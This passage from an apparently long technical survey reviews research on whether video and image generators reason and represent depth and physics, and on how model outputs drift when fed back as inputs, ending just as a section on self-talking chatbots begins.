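Wang and colleagues also report "aha moments", in which the running estimate shows a wrong answer and later changes to the right one. In one example, the estimate first shows the wrong number of rotated cubes and ends with the correct arrangement. Their evidence is a selection of examples, mainly from the tuned model.

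To check how often this happens, He and colleagues decoded running estimates from four open models and labelled how the visible solution changed between steps. The figures are percentages of videos.

| Steps compared | Unrecognisable | Unchanged | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 69.2 | 17.9 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 9.4 |
| 2 and 3 | 41.9 | 49.6 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 7.7 |
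| 3 and 4 | 22.2 | 70.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 6.8 |
| 4 and 10 | 6.8 | 69.2 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 23.1 |
| 10 and 20 | 0.0 | 75.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.8 |
| 20 and 40 | 0.0 | 90.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.4 |

The percentages are consistent with a sample of 117 videos, where 0.9 per cent is one video. If so, there were two corrections and five changes from right to wrong. The solutions kept changing, and a quarter of them changed between steps 10 and 20, later than in the small mazes. But the changes were almost always from one wrong answer to another. A search that evaluated its options should move towards right answers more often. However, the tasks were hard for these models, and a tuned model might correct itself more often on easier puzzles.

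The same benchmark covers commercial models from 2026. It has 27 tasks with realistic pictures, such as untying a knot, and multiplies a score for reaching the goal by a score for following the rules along the way. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 came first with 51.0 out of 100, ahead of MiniMax-H3 with 44.4 and Kling 3.0 with 44.0. Sora 2 scored 36.7, and Veo 3.1, a successor to Veo 3, scored 32.0. The benchmark includes a task only if at least one model solved a sample of it and at least one failed, so middling scores are partly a result of the design. An AI judge assigned the scores, and when it compared two videos, it agreed with people 73 per cent of the time.

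Luo and colleagues tested leading models on 38 kinds of task and found a similar imbalance. The videos looked good and moved smoothly but often broke the rules of logic puzzles.

### The effect of training on puzzle videos

Wang and colleagues' tuned model was trained on the collection described in *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026). Programs generated a million training examples from 100 kinds of puzzle, and each example includes a video of the correct solution. The extra training raised Wan2.2's score from 0.412 to 0.760 on new examples of puzzle types in the training set, and from 0.329 to 0.610 on 50 types that were not in it. People score above 0.95 on both sets of puzzles. Adding more training data eventually stopped helping.

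The model was tuned to solve visual puzzles, using videos that showed how to do it, which weakens the claim that the tuned model's behaviour is unplanned. Nobody trained it to display several candidates in its early estimates, but the squared-error objective is enough to produce them. The improvement on new puzzle types is more plausibly unplanned, depending on how new those types are.

He and colleagues compared three tuned models with their originals on the *VGI-Bench* tasks. They grouped the tasks by how closely their structure resembled that of the training puzzles. Each cell gives the score before and after tuning.

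| Model | Similar structure | Partly similar | Different structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2 | 15.3 → 55.8 | 17.8 → 34.9 | 29.2 → 35.4 |
| Wan2.1 | 11.3 → 25.1 | 17.0 → 20.2 | 25.6 → 22.0 |
| LTX-2.3 | 15.0 → 24.1 | 18.2 → 23.6 | 15.5 → 19.2 |

After tuning, Wan2.2 gained 40.5 points on tasks with a similar structure and 6.2 points on tasks with a different one. Some of the smaller gain may come from breaking fewer rules rather than solving more tasks. On the knot task, for example, the tuned model broke far fewer rules but untied hardly any more knots.

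In August 2026, a team overlapping with Wang and colleagues doubled the number of puzzle types to 300 (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *VBVR-Pro*). They report gains on seven outside benchmarks, often of more than 20 percentage points. To check that the models were not just matching familiar prompts to stock solutions, they changed the picture but kept the prompt the same, and the tuned models responded correctly. They also looked for close matches between the test cases and the training examples, and found none that could explain the results.

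Xu and colleagues compared more than 30 generators of different kinds. Video models did best on tasks that require keeping track of objects over time. Some of the other models alternate between text and pictures as they work towards an answer. When the researchers damaged or replaced an intermediate picture, the final answer got worse or changed in a predictable way. Later outputs in those models therefore depend on earlier ones, as proposed for video models in the chain-of-frames account.

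## Whether image and video models represent depth and physics

A video generator has to keep objects solid and in place from frame to frame to move a circle through a maze without crossing a wall. *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), OpenAI's technical report on the first Sora model, describes this kind of consistency as an emergent ability. When the camera moves in a Sora clip, people and scenery shift as they would in three-dimensional space. Objects often reappear after passing behind something else, and a burger can keep its bite marks. OpenAI built in no explicit assumptions about 3D or objects, and the report calls these properties "purely phenomena of scale".

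The report's evidence is a selection of clips. A few of them improve as training continues, but OpenAI gives no measurements of consistency for models of different sizes and does not describe the training data. OpenAI also lists failures, such as glass that does not shatter properly. *Video Generation Models as World Models* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) still cites Sora as showing an initial comprehension of physical laws.

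Correct output alone is weak evidence that a model represents depth or physics, because a clip can look right for other reasons. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) gives the example of an apple that may fall because the network models the scene, or only because the prompt said it would. Sora also has a prompt rewriter, which makes the second explanation harder to rule out. The evidence is better if researchers can read depth or speed from the network's internal activity. The most direct evidence comes from altering that activity and checking whether the output changes to match.

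### Depth inside Stable Diffusion

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, examined the first version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on pictures without depth information. They generated 1,000 images in 15 denoising steps each and kept 617, discarding corrupted pictures and those without depth, such as comic art. They used two other models to produce reference labels. MiDaS estimated the depth of every pixel, and TRACER outlined the main foreground object.

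Chen and colleagues trained linear probes on 246 images and tested them on the other 371. A linear probe predicts a value from a weighted sum of the network's internal activity. The researchers scored foreground predictions as twice the area shared by the predicted and reference foregrounds, divided by the sum of their areas, so 1 is a perfect match. They scored depth predictions by their error, so lower is better.

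| Source of the internal activity | Denoising step | Foreground overlap | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's denoising network | 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Stable Diffusion's denoising network | 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| The network that compresses and decompresses images | 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| The network that compresses and decompresses images | 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| A denoising network with random weights | 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

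The random network is an important control because a probe with thousands of internal values to choose from can find a fit by chance. By step 5, the probes did almost as well as at the end, although the picture still looked like static to a person. MiDaS could not recover the depth from the half-finished picture until step 11.

The last comparison puts MiDaS at a slight disadvantage because it received the noisy image. At step 5, the denoising network's running estimate of the final image may already show a blurred version of the layout. Applying MiDaS to that estimate would have better tested whether the network's internal activity contains depth information that the estimate lacks.

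### Why a successful probe is not enough

A probe's accuracy measures how well a network's activity predicts depth, but not what later layers do with that activity. Suppose a network stores a pixel's depth twice, as h₁ and h₂, and computes the picture from h₁ alone. A probe that reads only h₂ predicts depth perfectly, yet changing h₂ does not affect the picture. A probe can also predict depth from something merely correlated with it, such as height in the frame, since the ground near the bottom of a photograph is usually closer to the camera.

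Chen and colleagues therefore shifted the outline of the foreground object by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically, in a picture 512 pixels wide. During the first five denoising steps, they adjusted the model's internal activity until the probe's output matched the new outline. They left the prompt, starting noise and weights unchanged. Over 1,855 trials, the foreground object in the new picture had a median overlap of 0.69 with the shifted outline, compared with 0.46 for the object in the original picture. Shifting the whole depth map in the same way gave a median error of 0.63, compared with 1.02 without the intervention. Changes made late in denoising could not move the object effectively.

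The activity that these probes read affects the picture. It is less certain that the network uses this activity as depth, because moving a depth map sideways also moves the flat layout. In a more specific test, Chen and colleagues added a second object to the depth map and gave it increasing depth. The object appeared in the picture and receded, sometimes with a lens-like blur. However, they had also shrunk the object in the edited map to match perspective. They made these edits by hand and did not measure the results over many images.

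A later study of an image generator, *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, finds that the generator's internal activity predicts a scene's composition surprisingly well even before the first denoising step ends.

### Simulated balls outside the training range

Motion is harder to study in a commercial generator because its training data are undisclosed. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training their own diffusion models on simulated videos of a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, or a ball falling after a horizontal launch. The training sets contained 30,000 to 3 million videos, and the main models had 22 to 310 million weights. Each model received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest of a 32-frame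 clip. A program then measured the balls' velocities and averaged their absolute differences from the correct velocities.

For the ball at constant speed, the largest of these models with the most data had an error of 0.012 when speeds and sizes were within the training range. That is close to perfect, since the measuring program gives an error of 0.010 even on the simulator's own videos. Outside the range, the error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. More training data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. As a medium-sized model's training set grew a hundredfold in two stages, that error fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358.

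Kang and colleagues attribute these failures to models imitating the nearest training example. In one experiment, they trained a model on videos of slow and fast balls, but none at medium speed. Given a medium-speed ball, the model tended to slow it down or speed it up to match one of the two groups. They trained another model only on fast balls, moving in both directions. When given a slow ball moving right, this model sometimes reversed its direction, probably because a leftward video was the closest match in speed.

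Some properties matter more than others in determining what counts as "nearest". After training on red balls and blue squares, a model kept the colour of new objects but changed their shape, turning blue balls into squares and red squares into balls in all 1,400 tests. Similar tests of other pairs of properties gave the order, from most to least influential, as colour, size, velocity and shape.

The models did better at filling gaps than at going beyond the data. They handled unfamiliar speeds well when the gap in the training data was narrow, or when training examples surrounded it on all sides. They could also recombine familiar events. In a more complex simulation, each video contained four of eight types of object, which allows 70 combinations. Kang and colleagues tested the largest model, with 456 million weights, on ten combinations absent from its training data. People judged 67 per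 cent of its videos physically abnormal after training on 6 combinations, 18 per cent after 30, and 10 per cent after 60. The number of training videos rose with the number of combinations, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of more variety from the effect of more data.

These are small models with narrow training data. Web video covers a far wider range of events, including almost all everyday ones. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that a generator trained on it will look competent until it is prompted with an unusual event.

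### Filmed experiments

For *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) filmed 66 scenarios, such as a row of dominoes toppling towards a rubber duck that blocks the chain. They filmed each scenario twice from three angles, which gave 396 videos. Eight generators received the opening and had to produce the next five seconds. The Physics-IQ score measures how well the generated motion matches the real motion in place, time and amount, and also compares the pixels. A score of 100 means that the generated video matches the real one as well as two real takes of the same experiment match each other.

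The best generator, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5. Sora came last with 10.0, although its videos looked the most real. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model that accepts video, correctly picked out the generated clip from a pair 55.6 per cent of the time for Sora, close to guessing, and at least 74.8 per cent of the time for every other generator. Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physical accuracy. With only eight generators, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.71 to be significant, so a moderate one remains possible.

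Sora's score also exaggerates its physical errors. Sora often cut to a new shot despite instructions to keep the camera still, and the score counts a cut as wrong motion. It also received only a single frame, which cannot show how fast things are already moving. VideoPoet scored 20.3 with one frame and 29.5 with several. Cuts and single-frame input do not explain other errors. Given a scene in which a burning match descends into a glass of water, Runway Gen 3 generated frames that each looked fine but formed an impossible sequence, in which a candle appeared and the match lit it.

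### Physical plausibility inside video generators

A network may contain the relevant information even when its output is faulty. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) looked for this information using benchmark videos that come in physically possible and impossible versions. In an impossible version, an object might vanish behind a screen or pass through something solid.

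A generator starts from noise, so it has no internal activity for a video that already exists. Esmati and colleagues obtained some by running the sampler backwards, from the finished video to noise:

x(s + δ) = x(s) + δ · v

As before, s is the share of noise and v is the predicted velocity, while δ is the step size. With 100 steps, δ is 0.01, so a value of 0.8 with a velocity of −1.2 becomes 0.788. The researchers recorded the activity of every block of layers at each step. They then trained linear probes on 60 per cent of the videos to separate possible from impossible ones, and tested the probes on the rest.

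With the video halfway to noise, probes on a Wan model with 1.3 billion weights averaged 81 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50 per cent. The same method gave 71 per cent for V-JEPA 2, a Meta network trained to predict missing parts of videos. Probes on the compressed video, before it entered the generator, did no better than chance. The compressed video must contain the information, since the generator receives nothing else about the event, but the generator puts it in a form that a linear probe can read. On IntPhys 2, a harder benchmark with realistic scenes and a moving camera, accuracy fell to roughly 55 to 68 per cent for every model.

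Esmati and colleagues conclude that the generators encode physical plausibility even when their output breaks physical laws. Their evidence for the encoding comes from probes that classified videos the researchers supplied, while the evidence of faulty output comes mainly from other studies, including Kang and colleagues'. Recognising an impossible event in a finished video is also a different task from generating a physically plausible video.

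Their interventions show that the block where probes best read a property can be far from the blocks that most influence the video. They added noise to one of Wan's 30 blocks at a time during generation, then used the probes to score the resulting video. Noise in blocks 3 to 5 had the largest effect, but the probes read plausibility best from block 22. Noise damages everything a block computes, and the scoring relied on the probes, so this result does not show that Wan handles physics in the early blocks.

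Another result casts doubt on whether Wan needs the signal that the probes detect. When the noise was recovered in 20 backward steps instead of 100, it still reproduced the original video with only mild loss of quality, but the probes' accuracy dropped from 82 to 57 per cent. Esmati and colleagues infer that the physical information belongs to the exact path between noise and video. The result also suggests that a network can produce the video while passing through states from which a linear probe can extract very little of this information.

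The signal is weaker in generated videos. In *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026) took videos from seven generators, which people had rated for plausibility, and probed the activity these videos produced in another generator, CogVideoX-2B. The probe ranked a plausible video above an implausible one 53 to 71 per cent of the time, depending on which generator had made the videos, against 50 per cent by chance. When trained on one generator's videos and tested on another's, it averaged only 54 per cent. The probe may therefore have learned each generator's typical faults more than any general physics.

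Tang and colleagues also used the signal to steer generation. They adjusted the noisy video during generation to raise the score of a small network trained on the same activity, which substantially improved the physical consistency of videos from a larger CogVideoX model. An unsteered generator may still make no use of the signal.

A physics engine, the program that moves objects in a video game, stores a few variables such as velocity and reuses them in every calculation. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, tested whether V-JEPA 2 and a similar network organise physical information this way. Both networks analyse videos and do not generate them. About a third of the way through V-JEPA 2's layers, the direction of motion became readable from the internal activity, and so did the difference between possible and impossible events. But the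 two occupied almost entirely separate parts of that activity, so the network did not seem to reuse direction to judge plausibility. Direction itself was spread over dozens of dimensions, which supports accurate judgements but is far from the compact description that some researchers require for emergence.

*Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure* (2026) reports that researchers have used directions found by probes to change a video network's plausibility judgements and the predictions of learned simulators.

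### Asking for a particular gravity

If a generator has learned how gravity works, a user should be able to change its strength. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *PHYSWEEP*, gave three open generators a simple drawn scene and a prompt that described the conditions, such as gravity on the Moon or on Jupiter. They tracked the falling object in each video and fitted the standard equation

distance fallen = v₀t + ½gt²

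where t is time, v₀ the initial downward speed and g the acceleration due to gravity. They then plotted the measured g against the requested one. A slope of 1 means that the video follows the request, and a slope of 0 means that it ignores it. As a check, they ran simulator videos through the same procedure for all six physical properties in the study, which gave a slope of 1.0001.

For gravity, the slopes of the three generators were −0.015, 0.070 and −0.025. In CogVideoX, the random seed determined the result. One seed gave about 11.4 metres per second squared for every request from 5 to 15, and another gave about 7.1. These average 9.25, close to the Earth's 9.8, so a test that averaged over seeds could make the generator look roughly right. The initial noise also largely determined the maze routes in Wan2.2. CogVideoX and a second generator, DynamiCrafter, also made balls bounce with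 almost no loss of speed, whatever the prompt requested.

An unclear scale cannot explain this, because a generator that used the wrong number of pixels per metre would produce wrong values that still rose with the requested value. A stronger alternative is that the generators fail to connect words with motion, since Kang and colleagues' models could take a speed from three frames and continue it. Khanbayov and Kurban gave DynamiCrafter two frames, the second showing how far the object should have fallen, but the object barely fell for any value of g.

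The test has large gaps. For 10 of the 18 combinations of generator and property, no video contained motion that the program could fit. The gravity estimates for two of the three generators are also too imprecise to rule out a weak response. The drawn scenes look nothing like ordinary training videos, and newer versions of two of the generators already existed.

### Current models

The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that current video generators capture regularities that correlate with physics, such as objects falling and liquids flowing, but do not enforce physical laws as hard constraints. Training on video examples does not force a network to obey any law exactly, so a model's measured errors are more informative than whether it meets this demanding standard.

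Khanbayov and Kurban cite a measurement by Thozhiyoor and colleagues (2026), who used realistic scenes and more recent generators. Objects in the generated videos fell too slowly, as if under a constant gravity weaker than the Earth's. To rule out errors of scale and frame rate, Thozhiyoor and colleagues compared the timing of two falling objects. Without air resistance, an object dropped from four times the height takes twice as long to land, whatever the scale, frame rate or strength of gravity. The generators failed this test too, so the wrong scale or playback speed alone can't explain the slow falls.

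## What happens when a model's output is fed back to it

When a model's output repeatedly becomes its next input, a preference too weak to notice in a single output can determine the final result. Such loops are common. AI agents revise their own drafts while carrying out multi-step tasks, and some tools pass pictures and captions back and forth between models. The models' weights usually do not change during these loops.

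### Small preferences in a long chain

The simplest description of such a loop is a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. Suppose a loop circulates pictures with one of two themes. In each round, theme A turns into theme B with probability a = 0.02, and B turns into A with probability b = 0.20. The share of runs showing A stops changing when as many runs leave A as enter it, which gives

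share of A = b / (a + b) = 0.20 / 0.22 = 91 per cent

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, derive this formula for two competing languages. They also show that how quickly the share approaches its final value depends on 1 − a − b. Here that is 0.78, so 78 per cent of the gap between the present share and the final one remains after each round.

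| Rounds | Share of A if every run starts at A | Share of A if every run starts at B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 94% | 65% |
| 10 | 92% | 83% |
| 20 | 91% | 90% |

A has a 98 per cent chance of surviving each round and B an 80 per cent chance, so a visit to A lasts 50 rounds on average and a visit to B only 5. The final share of A depends only on the ratio of the probabilities of leaving A and B, so it would still be 91 per cent if both were ten times smaller. Convergence would be slower, however, with the gap between the current and final shares taking about 31 rounds to halve instead of 3.

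The starting state eventually stops affecting where the chain is likely to be only if the chain can get from every state to every other and does not follow a fixed cycle. If a and b are both 0, each theme is a sink, so the chain never leaves the one it starts in. If both are 1, the chain alternates between A and B forever.

The "present state" has to include everything that affects the next step. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) describes a language model's text generation as equivalent to a Markov chain with a finite number of states. When two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, the state is the transcript so far.

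### Chains of learners

Griffiths and Kalish modeled how languages change as they pass from person to person. Each person learns a language from examples the previous person produced, then produces examples for the next. The learners follow Bayes' rule and share a prior, which is the probability they give each language before hearing any examples. If each learner picks a language at random in proportion to its probability given the examples, then over many learners the chance of picking a particular language approaches its prior probability, whatever language the first person spoke.

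This happens because the distribution of languages stops changing once it matches the prior. At that point, the speakers' utterances occur exactly as often as the learners expect, so averaging the learners' conclusions over all those utterances gives the prior again. The prior affects every step of the chain, whereas the first speaker's language enters only at the start.

Learners who always choose the most probable language exaggerate the prior. Suppose two languages agree about half of all objects, speakers make mistakes 5 per cent of the time, and each learner hears one example. If the prior gives the first language 60 per cent, learners who choose at random, in proportion to each language's probability, end up speaking it 60 per cent of the time. Learners who choose the most probable language end up speaking it 95 per cent of the time, by Griffiths and Kalish's formulas. This is because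 half of the examples fit both languages equally well, and after hearing one of these, they always choose the language with the higher prior probability. The result is the same for any prior between 50 and 95 per cent.

Experiments with people fit the general idea. In one that Hintze and colleagues describe, people learned a mathematical relationship from one another in a chain, and the relationship tended towards a rising straight line whatever the first person had learned.

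*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) applies the same procedure to language models, to measure the probabilities they assign before they receive any evidence. This works only if a model chooses each option at random, in proportion to the probability it assigns that option. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) therefore looks for ways to tell random choices from deterministic ones. If a model nearly always takes its most probable option, a loop may show which option that is but greatly overstate its probability.

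### Pictures and captions in a loop

*Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on such loops, which joined two frozen models. Stable Diffusion XL generated a picture from a text prompt, and the captioner LLaVA described the picture in at most 50 words. The description became the next prompt. A search program chose the 100 starting sentences to be as different from one another as possible. Each sentence went through 100 rounds at each of seven captioner temperatures, from 0.1 to 1.3, making 700 runs in total.

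One run started with a prime minister studying documents about a fragile peace deal. Later pictures showed people reading in a library, then a luxurious room, and finally a luxurious room decorated in red.

Hintze and colleagues measured this drift as the cosine distance between the embeddings of two descriptions, which is 0 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. After 100 rounds, the average distance from the starting sentence was about 0.85 to 0.87 at every temperature. The distance between consecutive descriptions stopped shrinking after about 20 rounds, at roughly 0.13 for low temperatures and 0.22 for high ones, so the pictures kept changing.

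The final descriptions fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and cities at night. The same motifs appeared at all seven temperatures. Hintze and colleagues call the results "visual elevator music" and suggest that they reflect the stock photographs and tourist pictures in the training data.

The number 12 is uncertain. Hintze and colleagues used k-means clustering, which divides any data into as many groups as the user requests, even when the data are spread evenly. They chose the number beyond which extra groups improved the fit only a little. When they analysed each temperature separately, most gave roughly 15 to 20 groups. They take the lower total of 12 as a sign that the temperatures share motifs, but adding more runs cannot reduce the number of distinct motifs, so the total must depend partly on the method. Some groups are also very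 broad, such as landscapes and animals in dramatic light.

Many of the final pictures look alike, with recurring bridges, lone trees and rooms with three tall windows. Clustering the captions from the first round in the same way would show how much of this similarity the loop added. The captioner's instructions to describe each picture "in vivid, artistic terms" may also have contributed.

It is also unclear whether the motifs are permanent. In some runs of 1,000 rounds, the picture from round 100 seemed to keep coming back, but Hintze and colleagues did not analyse the long runs systematically, and they mention occasional moves from one motif to another. Runs of 100 rounds are too short to show whether a motif is permanent. If a motif had a 1 per cent chance of changing in each round, it would last 100 rounds on average, and 45 per cent of runs would show no change in their last 80 rounds.

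### Which model causes the drift

Hintze and colleagues also paired four image generators with four captioners and ran each of the 16 pairs 40 times. The choice of captioner explained 13.6 per cent of the variance in drift from one round to the next, and the choice of image generator explained 0.2 per cent. About 85 per cent of the variance was between runs of the same pair.

These percentages measure how much the content changed per round, not which motifs the runs reached. They may also overstate the captioner's role in the drift, because they are based on comparing captions. Any variation in the captioner's wording counts as drift, while a change in the picture counts only if it alters the caption.

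The image generator matters more when the caption leaves something out. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) ran photographs of people through a captioner and then Stable Diffusion 3.5. The people in the new pictures tended to look younger than those in the originals, and in pictures chosen for an emotion they more often looked female. Most captions used neutral words such as "person", and few mentioned age, so the image generator had to supply both gender and age. A language model estimated the ages and genders, and its errors could account for some of the shift. Trial loops had settled quickly, so the main experiments used only one round, and the long-run result could be more extreme.

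### A loop that did not settle

An earlier experiment found no common ending. In *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Conde, Cheung and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4o caption each image and its DALL-E 3 generate the next image from the caption. They started from 60 photographs of people, elephants, toilets, trains, apples and fire hydrants, and continued each run until it contained 40 images. A photograph of a child with a frisbee on a beach led to robed figures gathered beneath a glowing mandala among the planets.

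The original subject was still present in 68 per cent of runs at round 10 and in 40 per cent at the end. After the first few rounds, the similarity between consecutive pictures stayed about the same. Pictures from different runs did not become more alike, and neither did their descriptions. In this loop, the step from text to picture lost slightly more information than the step from picture to text.

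Conde and colleagues found temporary stable stretches, which they defined as at least four consecutive comparisons with above-median similarity. These averaged 1.73 per run and lasted 6.2 comparisons on average. Tossing a coin 39 times gives about 1.2 streaks of four or more heads, with an average length of about 5. Much of the apparent stability could therefore be due to chance.

The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In both, the change from one round to the next levelled off without reaching zero, as it would in a Markov chain whose state no longer depends on its starting point but keeps changing. Their results differ on how narrow the range of endings is. Conde and colleagues' visual measure could miss a shared motif, because it scored the similarity of two nearly identical bathrooms at only 0.51 out of 1. However, a comparison of the words in the descriptions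 should have detected one.

Caption length may also matter. GPT-4o could write up to 1,000 tokens, whereas LLaVA was limited to 50 words. A more detailed caption makes every change of theme less likely. If both probabilities in the two-theme chain fall by the same proportion, the chain reaches the same ending more slowly, so 40 rounds might have been too few. Nobody has tested this explanation, and Hintze and colleagues found that their distance measure was not comparable between short and long captions.

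### Paraphrases that alternate

Loops made only of text can settle into a repeating cycle. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences over 15 rounds, with each round's output used as the next round's input. The models tended to alternate between two versions. In one example, GPT-4o-mini called the US Senate's filibuster a "safeguard" in one round, a "protection" in the next, and then a "safeguard" again.

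Let d be the edit distance between two texts, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they are completely different. Wang and colleagues measure alternation by

τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

where Tᵢ is the text after round i. The value was 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, which had a relatively weak cycle. A high τ could also mean that the text had stopped changing. Comparisons between all pairs of rounds rule this out, because versions two rounds apart were more alike than versions one round apart.

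Wang and colleagues attribute the cycle to invertibility, meaning that if sentence B is a good paraphrase of sentence A, then A is also a good paraphrase of B. A paraphrase has to differ from its source, so the text cannot stay at A. If the model almost always rewords A as B and B as A, the text alternates between them. This is the two-theme chain with a and b both close to 1.

The probabilities that the models assigned to the texts support this account. At first, a new version was easy to predict from the old one, but the old one was hard to predict from the new. Over further rounds, both predictions became easy. Polishing a text, clarifying it and translating it back and forth gave similar cycles, with τ between 0.83 and 0.87. For translation, part of the pattern is built in, because the text alternates between two languages.

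In a stricter test, each paraphrase had to differ from the previous two versions, and the texts settled into a cycle of three. Invertibility predicts this change in cycle length, but a general tendency towards bland wording does not.

Wang and colleagues also tried to break the cycle:

- **Different prompts or models.** Choosing among four prompts at random did not stop the alternation, and nor did switching among four models. The models must therefore share some preferences about wording.
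- **A more demanding prompt.** Asking for greater variety in grammar and sentence structure lowered τ from 0.80 to 0.67.
- **Higher temperature.** The versions differed more, but the cycle remained until the text became nonsense.
- **Small edits.** Altering 5 per cent of the text after every round lowered τ from 0.77 to 0.73 with synonyms, to 0.66 with insertions and deletions, and to 0.62 with swapped words.

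In each round of the main experiment, the researchers generated ten paraphrases and kept the most probable one, much like the learners who always choose the most probable language. This favoured cycles, and picking one of the ten at random weakened the cycle. Ordinary chatbot use produces a single random draw, so it should show less alternation than the main experiment did.

### How much the prompt decides

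An agent can be told to paraphrase a text, which keeps its meaning fixed, or to change its meaning. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) divides loops into contractive ones, which settle in one region of meaning; oscillatory ones, which cycle among several; and exploratory ones, which do not settle.

The experiment used one model with 8 billion weights and one sentence about the power of music to connect people. One prompt was to make the sentence slightly more fluent without changing its meaning. Over 50 rounds, each version stayed close to the one before, with a similarity of 0.82 to 0.95, and the text settled in one region. Another prompt was to summarise the sentence and then negate its main idea. Similarity from one round to the next was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, and the text did not settle in a stable region.

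Tacheny concludes that the prompt determines the type of loop. The contrast is clear, but the prompts nearly guarantee it, since the model is instructed to preserve meaning in one loop and change it in the other. The test for stable regions also requires consecutive texts to be similar. A loop that alternated between a statement and its opposite would fail that test and could be misclassified as exploratory. Wang and colleagues' paraphrase cycles could be misclassified as contractive, because the two versions mean the same thing.

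A return to an earlier state is easier to define for computer programs. Some systems evolve programs by having a language model propose mutations and a test select the best results. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) removed the selection and accepted every valid mutation for 300 steps. The programs steered an agent around a grid and were written in a small language designed for the purpose. The researchers counted both distinct programs and distinct structures, ignoring details in the latter such as whether an instruction was "left" or "right".

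Fifty differently worded prompts and three starting programs gave 150 chains with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. In 87 per cent of the chains, fewer than 20 structures appeared, so more than 93 per cent of the mutations in those chains led back to a structure that had already appeared. One chain alternated between two programs for most of its 300 steps, much as the paraphrases did.

This study has a type of baseline that the caption experiments lack. A conventional mutation program, which replaces a random part of the code with new random code, produced about 270 programs and 143 structures per chain. The programming language's small size therefore cannot explain the repetition.

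Small differences in wording had large effects. Gurkan and colleagues repeated four of the prompts 30 times each, and the averages for three of them were:

| Instruction | Distinct programs | Distinct structures |
|---|---|---|
| Include "exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| Make "minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| Apply "a small mutation" | 52 | 1.7 |

Asking the model to explore did about as well as random mutation. Asking it for a small mutation explains why each step was small, but not why the chain stayed near its starting point, since many small changes can still lead far away. Gurkan and colleagues found it hard to predict from a prompt's wording how much a chain would explore.

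The result depends on the model as well as the prompt. When seven models were given the same four prompts, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 programs, all with the same structure, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs with 225 structures. The models ranked in much the same order for every prompt. Small differences between models mean little because each combination of model and prompt had only one chain, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance.

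### Retraining on generated data

In all these loops, a new prompt undoes the drift, because the model has not changed. Model collapse is different because the models themselves change. Developers train a new model on an earlier model's output, then train another on the new model's output, and rare kinds of content disappear. Conde and colleagues give the example of uncommon Spanish words. A model that has not learned them will not write them, so later models have fewer examples to learn from.

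Sampling alone can cause such losses, even if the model has no preference for common content. Suppose a model draws a lighthouse in one picture out of 1,000. A random sample of 1,000 of its pictures has a 37 per cent chance of containing no lighthouse. A new model trained only on that sample has no examples of one, so lighthouses may disappear permanently. In the two-theme chain with a frozen model, theme B is also rare, but it keeps its 9 per cent share indefinitely because A can always turn back into B.

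Vats, Crandall and Goree (2026), in *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models*, describe both processes as Markov chains. The state is the current picture if the model is frozen, and the distribution of pictures that the current model produces if it is retrained. They argue that either kind of loop ends with a narrow set of features if the influence of its starting point fades away and each round reduces variation in most of the directions in which the pictures can differ.

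One study compared retraining a diffusion model on generated images with repeatedly passing images through a frozen model. With handwritten digits, retraining left the digits recognisable but increasingly repetitive, while the frozen model gradually removed their finer details. With a more varied set of photographs, retraining destroyed most of the recognisable objects within five rounds, leaving simple textures and blobs of colour. The frozen model's images still roughly resembled the original classes, although the objects blended into one another.

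It is hard to demonstrate that the first condition is met. Vats and colleagues classify all their diffusion loops as forgetting their starting point, but one of the retraining loops, which used no class labels, was still drifting after 100 generations. In a different type of image model, which repeatedly turned horses into zebras and back, the pictures ended up in several separate groups instead of settling on one narrow set of features.

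## What happens when a language model talks to itself

When two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each reply becomes the next prompt. With no picture to describe or sentence to paraphrase, the direction of the conversation depends largely on the model's tendencies. Anthropic published the best-known experiment of this kind in May 2025, in the system card (a report on a model's testing) for Claude Opus 4.

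### The "spiritual bliss" ending

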